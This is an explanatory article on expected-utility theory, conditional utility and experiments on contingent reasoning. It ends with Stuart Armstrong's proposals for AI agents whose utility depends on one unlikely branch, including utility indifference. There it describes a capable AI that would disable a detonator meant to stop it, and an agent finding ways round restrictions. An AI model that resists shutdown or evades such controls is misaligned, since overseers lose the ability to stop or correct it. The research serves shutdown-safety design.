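# How expected-utility maximisers weigh unlikely branches: probability, conditional utility and the decision to act

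## Branches, probabilities and conditional utilities

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values bear on what it should choose. Its standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory, in which the agent rates each option by the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest rating. An agent that chooses this way is an expected-utility maximiser. The theory is normative, meaning that it concerns how agents ought to choose, which often differs from how people actually choose.

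An option is something the agent can do. A branch is one of several mutually exclusive ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual; most textbooks call it a "state" or "event". The agent does not know which branch is actual, so it gives each a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Decision theorists usually read these as the agent's degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the mathematics also allows them to be objective chances. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The preference need not be selfish, and utility is not a sum of money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, which makes sense only if the same ducats have different utilities for the two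 men.

The conditional utility of an option is its expected utility on the assumption that a given branch is actual. With U(a given B) for the conditional utility of option a in branch B, and P(B) for the branch's probability, the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(B) × U(a given B),

where the sum runs over all the branches. The number that multiplies a branch's conditional utility is the branch's weight. In standard theory the weight is just the probability, and the formula in this form assumes that the agent's choice does not itself make any branch more or less probable.

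In the encyclopedia's example, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, which has a utility of 0, and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, which has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

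The same comparison can be made branch by branch. The stake in a branch is the difference between two options' conditional utilities there, which is all the choice between them can change if that branch is actual. The stake is 5 in favour of the umbrella if it rains and 5 against it if it stays dry. Weighted by probability, the stakes are 3 and 2, so the umbrella is better by 1, which is also the difference between the two totals.

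### Dividing a branch more finely

"Rain" is a coarse description, and the walker could also distinguish drizzle from downpour. Suppose the 0.6 probability of rain divides into 0.4 for drizzle and 0.2 for downpour, and that the umbrella works better in a drizzle than in a downpour.

| Branch | Probability | Take: conditional utility | Take: product | Leave: conditional utility | Leave: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
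| No rain | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Rain, undivided | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Drizzle | 0.4 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Downpour | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.4 |

Whether the walker adds the "no rain" row to the undivided row or to the two finer ones, taking the umbrella comes to 5 and leaving it to 4. The reason is that the conditional utility of an option in the rain already is an average of its conditional utilities in drizzle and downpour, weighted two to one because drizzle is twice as probable. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, gives the general rule, which comes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. If E₁, E₂ and so on divide up a branch E, then

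U(a given E) = Σ P(Eⱼ) × U(a given Eⱼ) ÷ P(E).

Multiplying both sides by P(E) shows that E contributes as much to the total as its parts do together. Describing a possibility in more detail therefore doesn't change its influence.

### Preference on a supposition

An agent's conditional preferences are its preferences between options supposing that a certain branch is actual. The walker prefers to take the umbrella supposing it rains, and to leave it behind supposing it doesn't. In one kind of case, conditional preferences settle a choice without probabilities.

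In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage calls the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle: if an agent would not prefer f to g knowing that B obtains, and would not prefer f to g knowing that B does not obtain, then it does not prefer f to g. Apart from the assumption that preferences form an ordering, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

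He also admitted that it seldom decides anything by itself. The businessman's stakes favour the same choice in every branch, so their weighted sum favours it too, whatever the weights. The walker's stakes favour different choices in different branches, so the decision depends on how much weight each branch gets.

Savage defined conditional preference by substitution. He wanted to keep the word "knowing" out of his axioms because it would have brought in undefined notions that needed axioms of their own. Suppose two acts, f and g, are altered only outside an event B, so that they have the same consequences there. If the agent does not prefer the altered f to the altered g, then it does not prefer f to g given B. This definition works only if the choice of shared consequences makes no difference, which Savage's second postulate, P2, guarantees. For example, if f yields X in B, g yields Y in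 B, and both yield Z elsewhere, an agent that prefers g must still prefer it after W replaces Z in both.

Conditional preference in this sense also matches what the agent would plan to do on learning that B holds. Savage imagines a person who will find out whether B holds and then choose between f and g. Beforehand, the person has four possible plans, each combining a choice of f or g if B holds with a choice of f or g if it does not. A plan to choose g if B holds can be among the best exactly when the person does not prefer f to g given B.

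Some branches have no effect on any decision. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between every pair of acts given that event. In his theory, as long as the agent cares about something, the null events are those the agent is certain will not occur. An unlikely branch is not null, so it is still included in the expected-utility sum.

Writers now often use "sure-thing principle" for P2 alone, though Savage's informal principle covers more. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show that P2 and P3 are each equivalent to a dominance condition, and they combine the two into a single condition as a candidate for the full principle.

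The best-known objection comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the gamble in the second. In each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, so by P2 those tickets should make no difference, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money yields both preferences.

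One reply is that the sums of money don't fully describe the outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests including the agent's frustration in the outcome, because winning nothing when a large prize was almost certain is worse than winning nothing when that was likely all along. The two cases of winning nothing are then different outcomes, and the conflict with expected utility disappears. The reply seems right for people who do feel that way, but it makes outcomes depend on what might have happened in other branches, which causes trouble for Savage's way of constructing utility.

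### Three accounts of conditional utility

Savage treats acts as functions from states of the world to consequences. If an agent's preferences among all such acts satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to a choice of scale, for which the agent maximises expected utility. Conditional utility then follows from preferences among whole acts. Chai, Li and colleagues (2016) spell out the construction in *Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty*. They leave the act unchanged outside B, assign the same consequence c to every state within B, and vary c until the agent is indifferent between the original act and the altered one. The utility of that c is the act's conditional utility given B. For the walker without an umbrella, it is the utility of the single outcome, the same in drizzle and downpour, that the walker would accept in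 place of the actual mixture of outcomes.

Savage's construction needs a great many acts, and it includes one for every assignment of consequences to states. For a consequence to have the same utility in every state, its description must include everything that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is "lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "lemonade". One of Savage's acts therefore yields lemonade in hot weather in a state where the weather is cold, and it is hard to see what it would mean to have a preference about that act.

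The psychologist Duncan Luce had a different complaint, which he illustrated throughout his career with a trip from New York to Boston by airplane, bus, car or train. Suppose each trip could turn out in ten ways. A Savage state includes an outcome for each of the four trips, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 states, and the traveller needs 9,999 probabilities. These cover matters such as whether the airplane and the car would both have been late, which is irrelevant to the decision and which nobody could fully check afterwards, since the traveller makes only one of the trips. Considering each mode of travel separately requires 40 possibilities and 36 probabilities.

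Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, accordingly made conditional acts basic. A conditional act specifies consequences only for the states within some event, for instance only for the ways in which a car journey might go, and the agent has preferences between the car act on car states and the airplane act on airplane states. Conditional utility belongs directly to these acts. If A and B are events that cannot both happen, an act that combines f on A with g on B has the utility

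[P(A) × U(f given A) + P(B) × U(g given B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

The difficulty is that chance decides between A and B in the combined act, with the probabilities given by P, whereas the traveller decides between them when choosing the car or the airplane. Chai and colleagues agree with the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who objected in 1977 that the same event can hardly be both a matter of chance and a matter of choice. Luce's later work dropped such combinations. Chai and colleagues instead keep Savage's 10,000 states but count a set of states as an event only if it concerns a single mode of travel. The traveller then again needs just 36 probabilities and never has to consider joint delays.

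Another problem with Fishburn's theory of conditional utility is that it requires, for any two events, an act that the agent would prefer to perform under the first rather than under the second. In Joyce's counterexample, the first event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes, and the second is a thousand years of peace and happiness. No act could be good enough under the first event to make the agent prefer performing it there. Joyce's own theorem takes preference under a supposition as basic and does not require such acts.

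Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, went furthest from Savage. In his theory of 1965 acts, events and outcomes are all propositions, and every proposition the agent considers possible has a desirability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways in which p could be true, then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p).

Desirability is thus already a conditional expectation, and the conditional utility of option a in branch B is the desirability of "a and B". The characteristic axiom is averaging, which requires that if p and q cannot both be true, the desirability of "p or q" lies between theirs, or equals both if they are equal. Bradley (2006) summarises this in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* as "No prospect is better (worse) than its best (worst) realisation". In the umbrella table, leaving the umbrella is worth 1 in a drizzle and −2 in a downpour, and its value in the rain, 0, lies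 between the two.

Each weight in Jeffrey's formula is a probability given the act, so the formula doesn't require impossible acts or states that are independent of the agent's choice. But preferences alone generally constrain probabilities less than they do in Savage's theory. Bradley argues that the two theories are compatible. Savage's rule gives the value of a conditional prospect, such as "wet if it rains, dry if it does not", while Jeffrey's gives the value of a plain proposition that could be true in several ways. Bradley derives both rules from one set of axioms.

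### The zero and the unit of utility

Preferences determine utility only on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, as with temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and a utility of 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales represent the same preferences because both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

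The decision depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities as well as on the ranking of the outcomes. If the walker's utilities were 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 2 for wet, the ranking would be unchanged, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

So calling a branch "worth 1,000" means nothing without saying what it is compared with. If we add 1,000 to both entries in the downpour row of the table, each option's total rises by 200, to 205 and 204, and taking the umbrella is still better by 1. Bradley's definition of conditional desirability reflects this by subtracting the desirability of B from the desirability of "a and B". The subtracted amount is the same for every option, so it cancels in any comparison within the branch. A branch in which both options have a utility of 1,000 gives the agent no reason to choose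 one over the other. If one option has a utility of 1,000 there and the other has 0, the stake is 1,000. Whether that is large depends on the stakes in the other branches, measured in the same unit.

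## When an expected-utility maximiser acts on an unlikely branch

The simplest case has two branches and two options, acting and doing nothing. In the first branch, which has probability p, acting is better by G. In the second, which has probability 1 − p, acting is worse by L. G and L are the sizes of the two stakes. An expected-utility maximiser acts exactly when

pG > (1 − p)L,

which, after dividing both sides by pL, becomes

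G/L > (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is the odds against the first branch, which are 9 when p is 1/10, 99 when p is 1/100, and 999 when p is 1/1,000. So the agent acts on an unlikely branch if G is more than that many times L.

Take a homeowner who puts the probability of a flood at 1/1,000. Sealing her door costs 2 units of utility if no flood comes. If one does come, the seal saves her 3,000 units, with the cost of sealing already subtracted. Compared with doing nothing, sealing is worth

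(1/1,000 × 3,000) − (999/1,000 × 2) = 3 − 1.998 = 1.002,

so she seals the door. If the seal would save only 1,500 units, the sum is 1.5 − 1.998 = −0.498, and she leaves the door alone. The break-even saving is 999 × 2 = 1,998 units. In both cases she is equally confident that no flood will come and that any work on the door would be wasted.

Solving for p instead shows how accurate her estimate has to be. Acting is better when p exceeds L/(G + L). For the 3,000-unit saving, that threshold is 2/3,002, or 1 in 1,501, so she should seal the door even if she is unsure whether the probability of a flood is 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,400.

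A large enough G satisfies the rule however small p is. This causes trouble in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomical reward in return.

### Acts that will probably be wasted

Many people are reluctant to choose an act that will probably achieve nothing. *Expected Utility Maximization* (Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, 2024) discusses a donor who can either save one life for certain or pay for a medicine that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. Paying for the medicine is better by 999 lives if it works and worse by one if it fails. The possible gain is 999 times the possible loss, while the odds against the medicine working are only 99 to 1, so a donor who values every life equally pays for the medicine, which saves 10 lives in expectation.

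The usual defence is that such choices pay off in the long run. Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 1*, thinks this isn't good enough. Some choices come only once, and a person can change careers only a few times. Repetition also doesn't help if the attempts all succeed or fail together. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone who reasons this way joins the effort to deflect it, the effort still has a 95% chance of being irrelevant.

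Carlsmith and Balasubramanian offer an argument, which works for a single choice, that a 1% chance of saving a thousand people is better than saving one for certain. A thousand people are stranded on an island, and a pirate captain will save them all if someone draws ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. Bob, one of the thousand, has a 1% chance of rescue. It makes no difference to Bob if the captain ties his rescue to ball 2 instead, and the same is true for everyone else. The captain can therefore assign ten people to each ball without changing anyone's chances. Ten people are then saved whichever ball is drawn, which is clearly better than saving one.

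The argument assumes that if a change makes no difference to any individual, it makes no difference to the value of the whole. Someone who thinks it important that at least somebody survives will prefer the spread-out arrangement to the original, so they won't accept that the two are equivalent. The argument also assumes that saving 1,000 people is 1,000 times as good as saving one, which expected utility theory doesn't require. Under the theory, the donor should pay for the medicine if saving 1,000 people has more than 100 times the utility of saving one, and it is up to the donor to judge whether it does.

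### The stake and the utility of a branch

The threshold rule does not depend on how good or bad a branch is. Suppose the house stands so low that a flood would destroy it whether or not the homeowner seals the door. She would now lose 500,000 units in a flood, but the stake is zero. Sealing is worth −1.998 units compared with doing nothing, so she does nothing, and she would do the same if the loss were 50 million.

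Suppose there is also a 1/1,000 chance that a water main will burst in the street. The burst would ruin only the ground-floor furniture, worth 3,000 units, which the seal would save. She now seals the door because of the water main, although the flood would be far worse. Branches with good outcomes can also guide a choice. Someone with a lottery ticket has a reason to keep it safe, because losing a winning ticket would be very costly.

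A stake depends on which options the agent is comparing. If the homeowner can buy insurance, the flood that destroys her house has a large stake after all, because insurance would let her rebuild. Before ignoring a terrible branch, she needs to check that none of her options would make a difference there.

### Stakes in one branch only

A branch without a stake adds nothing to the weighted sum, even if it is almost certain to be actual. If only one branch has a stake, the difference in expected utility between the two options is that stake times the branch's probability, p. The option that is better in that branch is then better overall for any p above zero, however small.

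Suppose the homeowner has decided to seal the door and is choosing between a rubber seal and a foam one. They cost the same and are equally easy to fit, but in a flood the rubber seal would save 500 units more. At a flood probability of 1/1,000, the rubber seal's expected advantage is 0.5 units. At one in a million it is 0.0005 units, and she still chooses rubber, just as she would if the flood were certain. In Savage's terms, she is indifferent between the seals given no flood, so her preference given a flood determines her choice.

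Her beliefs have not changed. She would refuse an even-money bet that a flood will come, and she does not move her furniture upstairs. She treats the flood as certain only when her choice would make no difference without one.

This behaviour can disappear when the options also differ in other branches. If the rubber seal costs 1 unit more when there is no flood, its advantage of 0.5 is smaller than the expected extra cost of 0.999, and she buys the foam. At a flood probability of one in a million, an extra cost of a thousandth of a unit is enough to make her buy the foam. The less likely the branch, the more closely the options must match in all the others for it to decide her choice. Designers who want an artificial agent to behave this way therefore try to make the stakes in all other branches exactly zero.

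### Opposite stakes, fixed budgets and tests

Two unlikely branches can favour different choices. Suppose the homeowner already owns a seal and loses nothing by fitting it. In a flood, which has a probability of 1/1,000, the seal saves her 3,000 units. In a fire, which has a probability of 1/2,000, it blocks an exit and makes her lose 5,000. The two never happen together, and the seal makes no difference otherwise. Fitting it therefore has an expected gain of 3 units from the flood branch and an expected loss of 2.5 from the fire branch, so she fits it.

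The 99.85% probability that neither disaster happens has no effect on this choice. Only the ratio of the two small probabilities matters, so she would decide the same way if both were a thousand times smaller. She chooses as if one of the disasters were certain to happen, with a probability of 2/3 for the flood and 1/3 for the fire. But if the probability of a fire alone rose above 1 in 1,667, she would leave the seal off. When unlikely branches favour opposite actions, a modest error in one estimate can reverse the decision.

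Similar reasoning applies to a fixed budget. Suppose she has 40 hours to divide between protecting the house against floods, with a probability of 1/1,000, and against burglaries, with a probability of 1/100. If each hour saves 100 units in a flood or 8 units in a burglary, an hour spent on floods is worth 0.1 units in expectation and an hour spent on burglaries is worth 0.08. So she spends all 40 hours on floods, although a burglary is ten times as likely.

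Usually the first hours do more good than the later ones. Suppose instead that each doubling of the time spent adds 300 units to the saving in a flood, or 10 units to the saving in a burglary. The expected gain from a doubling is then 0.3 for floods and 0.1 for burglaries. The best division is 30 hours for floods and 10 for burglaries, because an extra hour then adds the same expected saving to either. If both probabilities fell by the same factor, the division would stay the same. Such a fall would change the hours she spends on each only if she could also spend the time on something unrelated, such as paid work.

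She may also be able to find out which branch is actual before she acts. The seal that saves 1,500 units isn't worth fitting without a warning, but with a perfectly reliable flood warning, she could fit it only when a flood was coming. She would gain 1,500 units with a probability of 1/1,000 and never lose 2 units on an unneeded seal, so the warning is worth up to 1.5 units to her. She would fit the seal that saves 3,000 units even without a warning, so in that case the warning is worth up to 1.998 units, the expected loss it prevents. In general, a perfect test is worth the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L.

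An imperfect test can be nearly as good as a perfect one. If the warning always sounds before a flood but also sounds in 1% of cases without one, the probability of a flood after a warning is only about 1 in 11. The odds against a flood are about 10 to 1, far below the ratio of 750 between 1,500 and 2, so she seals the door whenever she hears the warning. The warning is worth 1.5 − (0.00999 × 2), or about 1.48 units. It would be worth nothing if she were choosing between equally priced rubber and foam seals, because she would buy the rubber one whatever she learned. So an agent may give up some utility to investigate an unlikely branch that it would otherwise ignore, but it has no reason to do so for a branch that already settles its choice.

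### Voting

In an election, the probability p that a vote is decisive cancels when a voter chooses between candidates, but not when they decide whether to go to the polls. In a two-candidate race, one person's vote changes who wins only if the other votes are split evenly enough. If the voter cares only about who wins, their choice of candidate matters only in that branch. Once inside the polling booth, they should therefore vote for the better candidate, however unlikely their vote is to be decisive.

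Going to the polls, however, takes time whether or not the vote turns out to be decisive. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, write the gain from voting as

pB − c,

where p is the probability of a decisive vote, B is the benefit of the preferred candidate's victory and c is the net cost of voting. This is the threshold rule again, with G equal to B − c and L equal to c.

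Their first example is a close election with a million voters, in which each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote. The chance that one vote is decisive is about 1 in 120,000. If the result is worth $10,000 to the voter personally, voting is worth about 8 cents. If the voter also thinks that the better candidate would benefit each citizen by $10 on average, and there are three citizens for every voter, the total benefit is $30 million and the expected benefit of one vote is $250. A voter who counts benefits to others at a tenth of their value should vote if doing so costs less than $25.

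The $250 doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, because in an election ten times as large, a decisive vote is about a tenth as likely but affects ten times as many people. The voter's own expected benefit does shrink, so Edlin and colleagues conclude that even a mostly selfish person should vote for what seems best for everyone. In the example, a decisive vote is worth $3 million in discounted benefits to others and $10,000 to the voter. Both amounts are conditional on the vote being decisive, so p doesn't affect the comparison.

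In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls taken shortly before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the probability of a tie there, given that it was necessary. The average voter's chance was 1 in 60 million, but in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado it was about 1 in 10 million.

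If the election outcome was worth $10 to each of roughly 300 million Americans, the total stake was $3 billion. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election made the average voter's vote worth $50, and a 1 in 10 million chance made a vote in the four states worth $300. Discounting benefits to others to a tenth reduces these values to $5 and $30. A voter who valued the time it takes to vote at $15 should have voted in New Mexico, but not somewhere with the average chance. For a purely selfish voter with $10,000 at stake, a vote was worth only a tenth of a cent, even in New Mexico.

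Some estimates of p are far lower. Edlin and colleagues criticise the political scientist Keith Dowding for using a figure of 10⁻⁹⁰, which would make voting pointless for any realistic benefit. They point out that over 500 congressional elections in the past century were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. The philosopher Toby Ord has since found a lower bound, which Gelman presented in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. In a one-level election whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of a decisive vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. Voting is therefore worthwhile, roughly, when the better candidate's benefit to the average citizen outweighs the time and effort of voting. Someone who accepted Dowding's figure might not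 vote, but would have no reason to choose a different candidate.

Actual turnout does not follow p closely. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) found that subjects in laboratory elections where voting was costly were more likely to vote the further ahead they expected their side to be. If people voted because they might be decisive, they should vote less when they expect a comfortable win.

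### Experiments on contingent reasoning

Economists use the term "contingent thinking" for reasoning about what to do in each branch where the choice matters. Voting is a good test of it because the branch where a vote is decisive can contain information. On a jury that must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and their votes are evidence of guilt. A juror with weak evidence of innocence may therefore do better to vote to convict. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) argues that a voter should suppose she is decisive because "in any other state of affairs her action is inconsequential".

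Early jury experiments suggested that people can do this. Under a unanimity rule, subjects often voted to convict against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. In Ward's dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, many subjects voted as if they had supposed themselves decisive in several versions of the jury game, but subjects largely failed to do so in another version. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, however, subjects used what they could learn from votes already cast, but did not reliably use what they could have inferred from supposing their own vote decisive.

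Such results are hard to interpret, because the right vote depends on what a juror expects the others to do. A juror might also vote to convict to avoid being the one who lets the defendant go. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) removed both problems by replacing the other voters with computers whose rules every subject knew.

A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and a computer program selects one at random. The subject votes Red or Blue without seeing it. Two computer voters do see it. If the ball is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each independently votes Blue with a known probability and Red otherwise. The subject wins $2 if the majority names the ball's colour. With seven red balls and a probability of one half, the possibilities are:

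| Ball | Computers' votes | Probability | Payoff from voting Red | Payoff from voting Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both Red | 0.70 | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | Both Red | 0.075 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | One each | 0.15 | $0 | $2 |
| Blue | Both Blue | 0.075 | $2 | $2 |

The vote matters only in the third row, where the ball is blue. Voting Blue is therefore never worse and sometimes better, even though the ball is probably red.

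Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper reports three experiments with 237 subjects in total. In the first, subjects played 45 rounds with different jars and rules. Only about 10% voted correctly from the start. By round 40, 19% of the 60 subjects who received no feedback voted correctly, compared with 47% of the 58 who learned the result of each round. Most of the others voted for the more common colour, or for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose.

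Hints made little difference. Of the 76 subjects who were still voting incorrectly, 38 correctly identified the ball's colour when asked what it would be if the computers disagreed, but only one of the 76 then began to vote correctly. A full written explanation, however, raised the share of correct voters from 28% to 57% in the group without feedback. Varying the jars and rules does not seem to have been the problem either. Esponda and Vespa kept both fixed for 59 other subjects who received feedback, and 49% of them voted correctly by round 40, according to the published paper's online appendix.

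In the second experiment, 58 subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. About three quarters now voted correctly when the computers disagreed. They could evidently work out what a disagreement meant, and they tried to do so even though their votes were unlikely to be decisive. Yet when the same subjects advised someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes, only 21% gave the right advice. Their difficulty was in reasoning from a disagreement that had not yet happened.

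Cohen and Li model this pattern in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). In their model, people draw inferences from actions they have seen but neglect actions they have to imagine. Standard game theory predicts correct voting in both experiments, and an older theory, in which people ignore the link between others' actions and what those others know, predicts mistakes in both. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) points out that many such failures in auctions, elections and markets occur when the subject has to infer other people's private information from a result those people helped to produce. But about 64% of subjects still failed to vote correctly in Esponda and Vespa's third experiment, which used computers that knew nothing about the ball.

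In a later, larger study, *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) gave 1,164 subjects problems in which the choice matters only in some branches. One group saw each problem in its standard form. Another group was told what they would receive in the branches where their choice made no difference, and then chose what to do in case one of the other branches was the actual one. Both groups chose before learning anything about the outcome, so only the presentation differed. The table gives the share of subjects whose choices were dominated or inconsistent when each subject saw only one version of one problem.

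| Problem | Standard form | Contingent form |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| Auction | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Ellsberg's urn | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, common ratio | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Allais, common consequence | 19.1% | 28.6% |

The common-ratio problem tests directly whether p cancels. Subjects chose between $4 for certain and an 80% chance of $5.30. They also faced the same choice with only a 15% chance that it would count; otherwise they would receive nothing. The 15% should cancel, but half the subjects chose differently in the two cases, most often taking the certain $4 in the first and the gamble in the second. The contingent form halved this inconsistency. In the common-consequence problem, the one with numbered tickets described earlier, the increase in consistency was not statistically significant.

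Esponda and Vespa tried telling subjects where their choice mattered in two problems, the committee vote and Ellsberg's urn, but this did not help significantly in either. Subjects did better only when they had to choose as if the relevant branch were actual. The errors in the committee vote are plainly mistakes, since voting for the more common colour can only lose money. Inconsistent choices in the urn and Allais problems are less clearly mistakes, because someone might care about what happens in the other branches. When the same people saw both forms of the urn problem, 13% switched from consistent to inconsistent choices in the contingent form, while nearly three times as many switched the other way.

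People also make the opposite mistake, reasoning from one branch when others matter too. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe a buyer bidding for a company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner. The company is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer, and the owner accepts any offer that at least matches the owner's own value. If the buyer offers 120, they gain 60 when the value is high and lose 90 when it is low. If they offer 20, they gain 10 when the value is low and buy nothing when it is high.

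The high offer earns the buyer 60 more than the low offer if the company's value is high, and 100 less if it is low. A buyer who maximises expected money should therefore make the high offer only if the probability of a high value exceeds 100/160, or 62.5%. At 50%, the low offer is better, but only about 20% of subjects chose the offer that was best given their attitude to risk. Subjects who made the high offer, 120, tended to mention the possible gain of 60 in their advice to later participants and ignore the possible loss of 90. In another version, both companies existed and the buyer made one offer to both, so the gain and the loss would both happen. The share of subjects who chose correctly more than doubled.

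## Agents made to care about one branch only

If an agent's options differ in utility only in one unlikely branch, the agent acts as if that branch were certain. This seldom happens by accident. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed designing an artificial agent's utility function to produce this behaviour. The agent would act as if it held a false belief, although its beliefs were accurate.

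Take an ordinary utility function u and an unlikely event X. Armstrong's agent has utility u in worlds where X happens, and a constant utility C in every world where it doesn't. The expected utility of an option a is then

P(not X) × C + P(X) × U(a given X),

where U(a given X) is the option's conditional utility, measured by u. If nothing the agent does can change P(X), it has a stake only where X happens, so it picks the option that is best given X, as an agent certain of X would. The size of C makes no difference.

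An agent that actually held a false belief would be harder to work with than Armstrong's agent, which doesn't have one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent might discover that its belief is false. If it didn't, it might revise its other beliefs to fit, for example by inventing new laws of physics.

### The noisy wire

In Armstrong's example, a signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas and nearly always arrives intact. With a minute probability ε, however, the gas molecules move in just the way needed to erase the signal and replace it with a random one. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and it serves as X. At the far end of the wire is a second AI, which switches on if it receives a particular 100-bit code and erases itself if it receives any other. The engineers send the correct code. The first AI knows all this, and its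 utility is constant unless the miracle happens.

| What happens | Probability | Second AI | Does the first AI have a stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code arrives intact | 1 − ε | On | No |
| Noise replaces the code with a different one | ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Erased | Yes |
| Noise replaces the code with an identical one | ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | On | Yes |

If a miracle occurs, all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, so the correct code has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of coming out, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The first AI therefore plans as if the second will almost certainly fail to start.

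Suppose the agent can spend the morning preparing to do the second AI's work itself. Preparing gains 10 units of u if the second AI erases itself and loses 1 unit if the second AI comes on. An agent with utility u in every world would compare an expected gain of about 10ε with an expected loss of about 1, and would not prepare. Armstrong's agent ignores the loss in the first row of the table and counts only the loss in the third row, which is about 10³⁰ times less likely than the second. So it prepares, and would do so unless the loss were more than about 10³¹ units.

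Then the code arrives, as the agent expected. This rules out the second row, and of the two that remain, the agent has something to gain or lose only in the third. It now acts as if noise had overwritten the code with an identical one. It therefore treats the second AI as switched on, so it abandons its preparations.

It knew all along that it would almost certainly do this. But nearly all the probability of a reversal is in the first row, where its utility is C whatever it did that morning. The probability of a reversal that lowers its utility is only ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

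The example works only if the agent is never certain that no miracle has happened. If it were, it would be indifferent between all its actions. The engineers also need to consider how people would react to a real miracle, because the agent plans for that situation. Before the code arrives, for instance, the agent may plan around engineers who are baffled that a correct code has failed.

Armstrong also describes a version without the gas. A computer runs the agent to find out how probable the agent considers each of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings, then sends the one the agent considers least likely. If strings tie, it sends the first of them in order. Raising a string's probability makes the computer less likely to send it, so the agent seems forced to rate all the strings equally probable. Anyone who knows the rule for ties can then predict that the computer will send a hundred zeros. Armstrong prefers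 the wire, because the agent might find a way round the computer's restrictions or might not spread its probabilities perfectly evenly.

### Utility indifference

The wire example developed from an earlier proposal. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI with unclear motives and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would neutralise the detonator first. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that it doesn't care whether the explosives go off.

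The explosives depend on a measurement with two possible results, 0 and 1, and a result of 1 is very likely to set them off. For each possible history up to the measurement, let U₀ and U₁ be the AI's conditional utilities given the two results. Worlds with result 0 keep their utility u. Worlds with result 1 get the new utility

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v over the result-1 worlds is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀. Both branches now have the same conditional utility, so the AI gains nothing by making either more likely.

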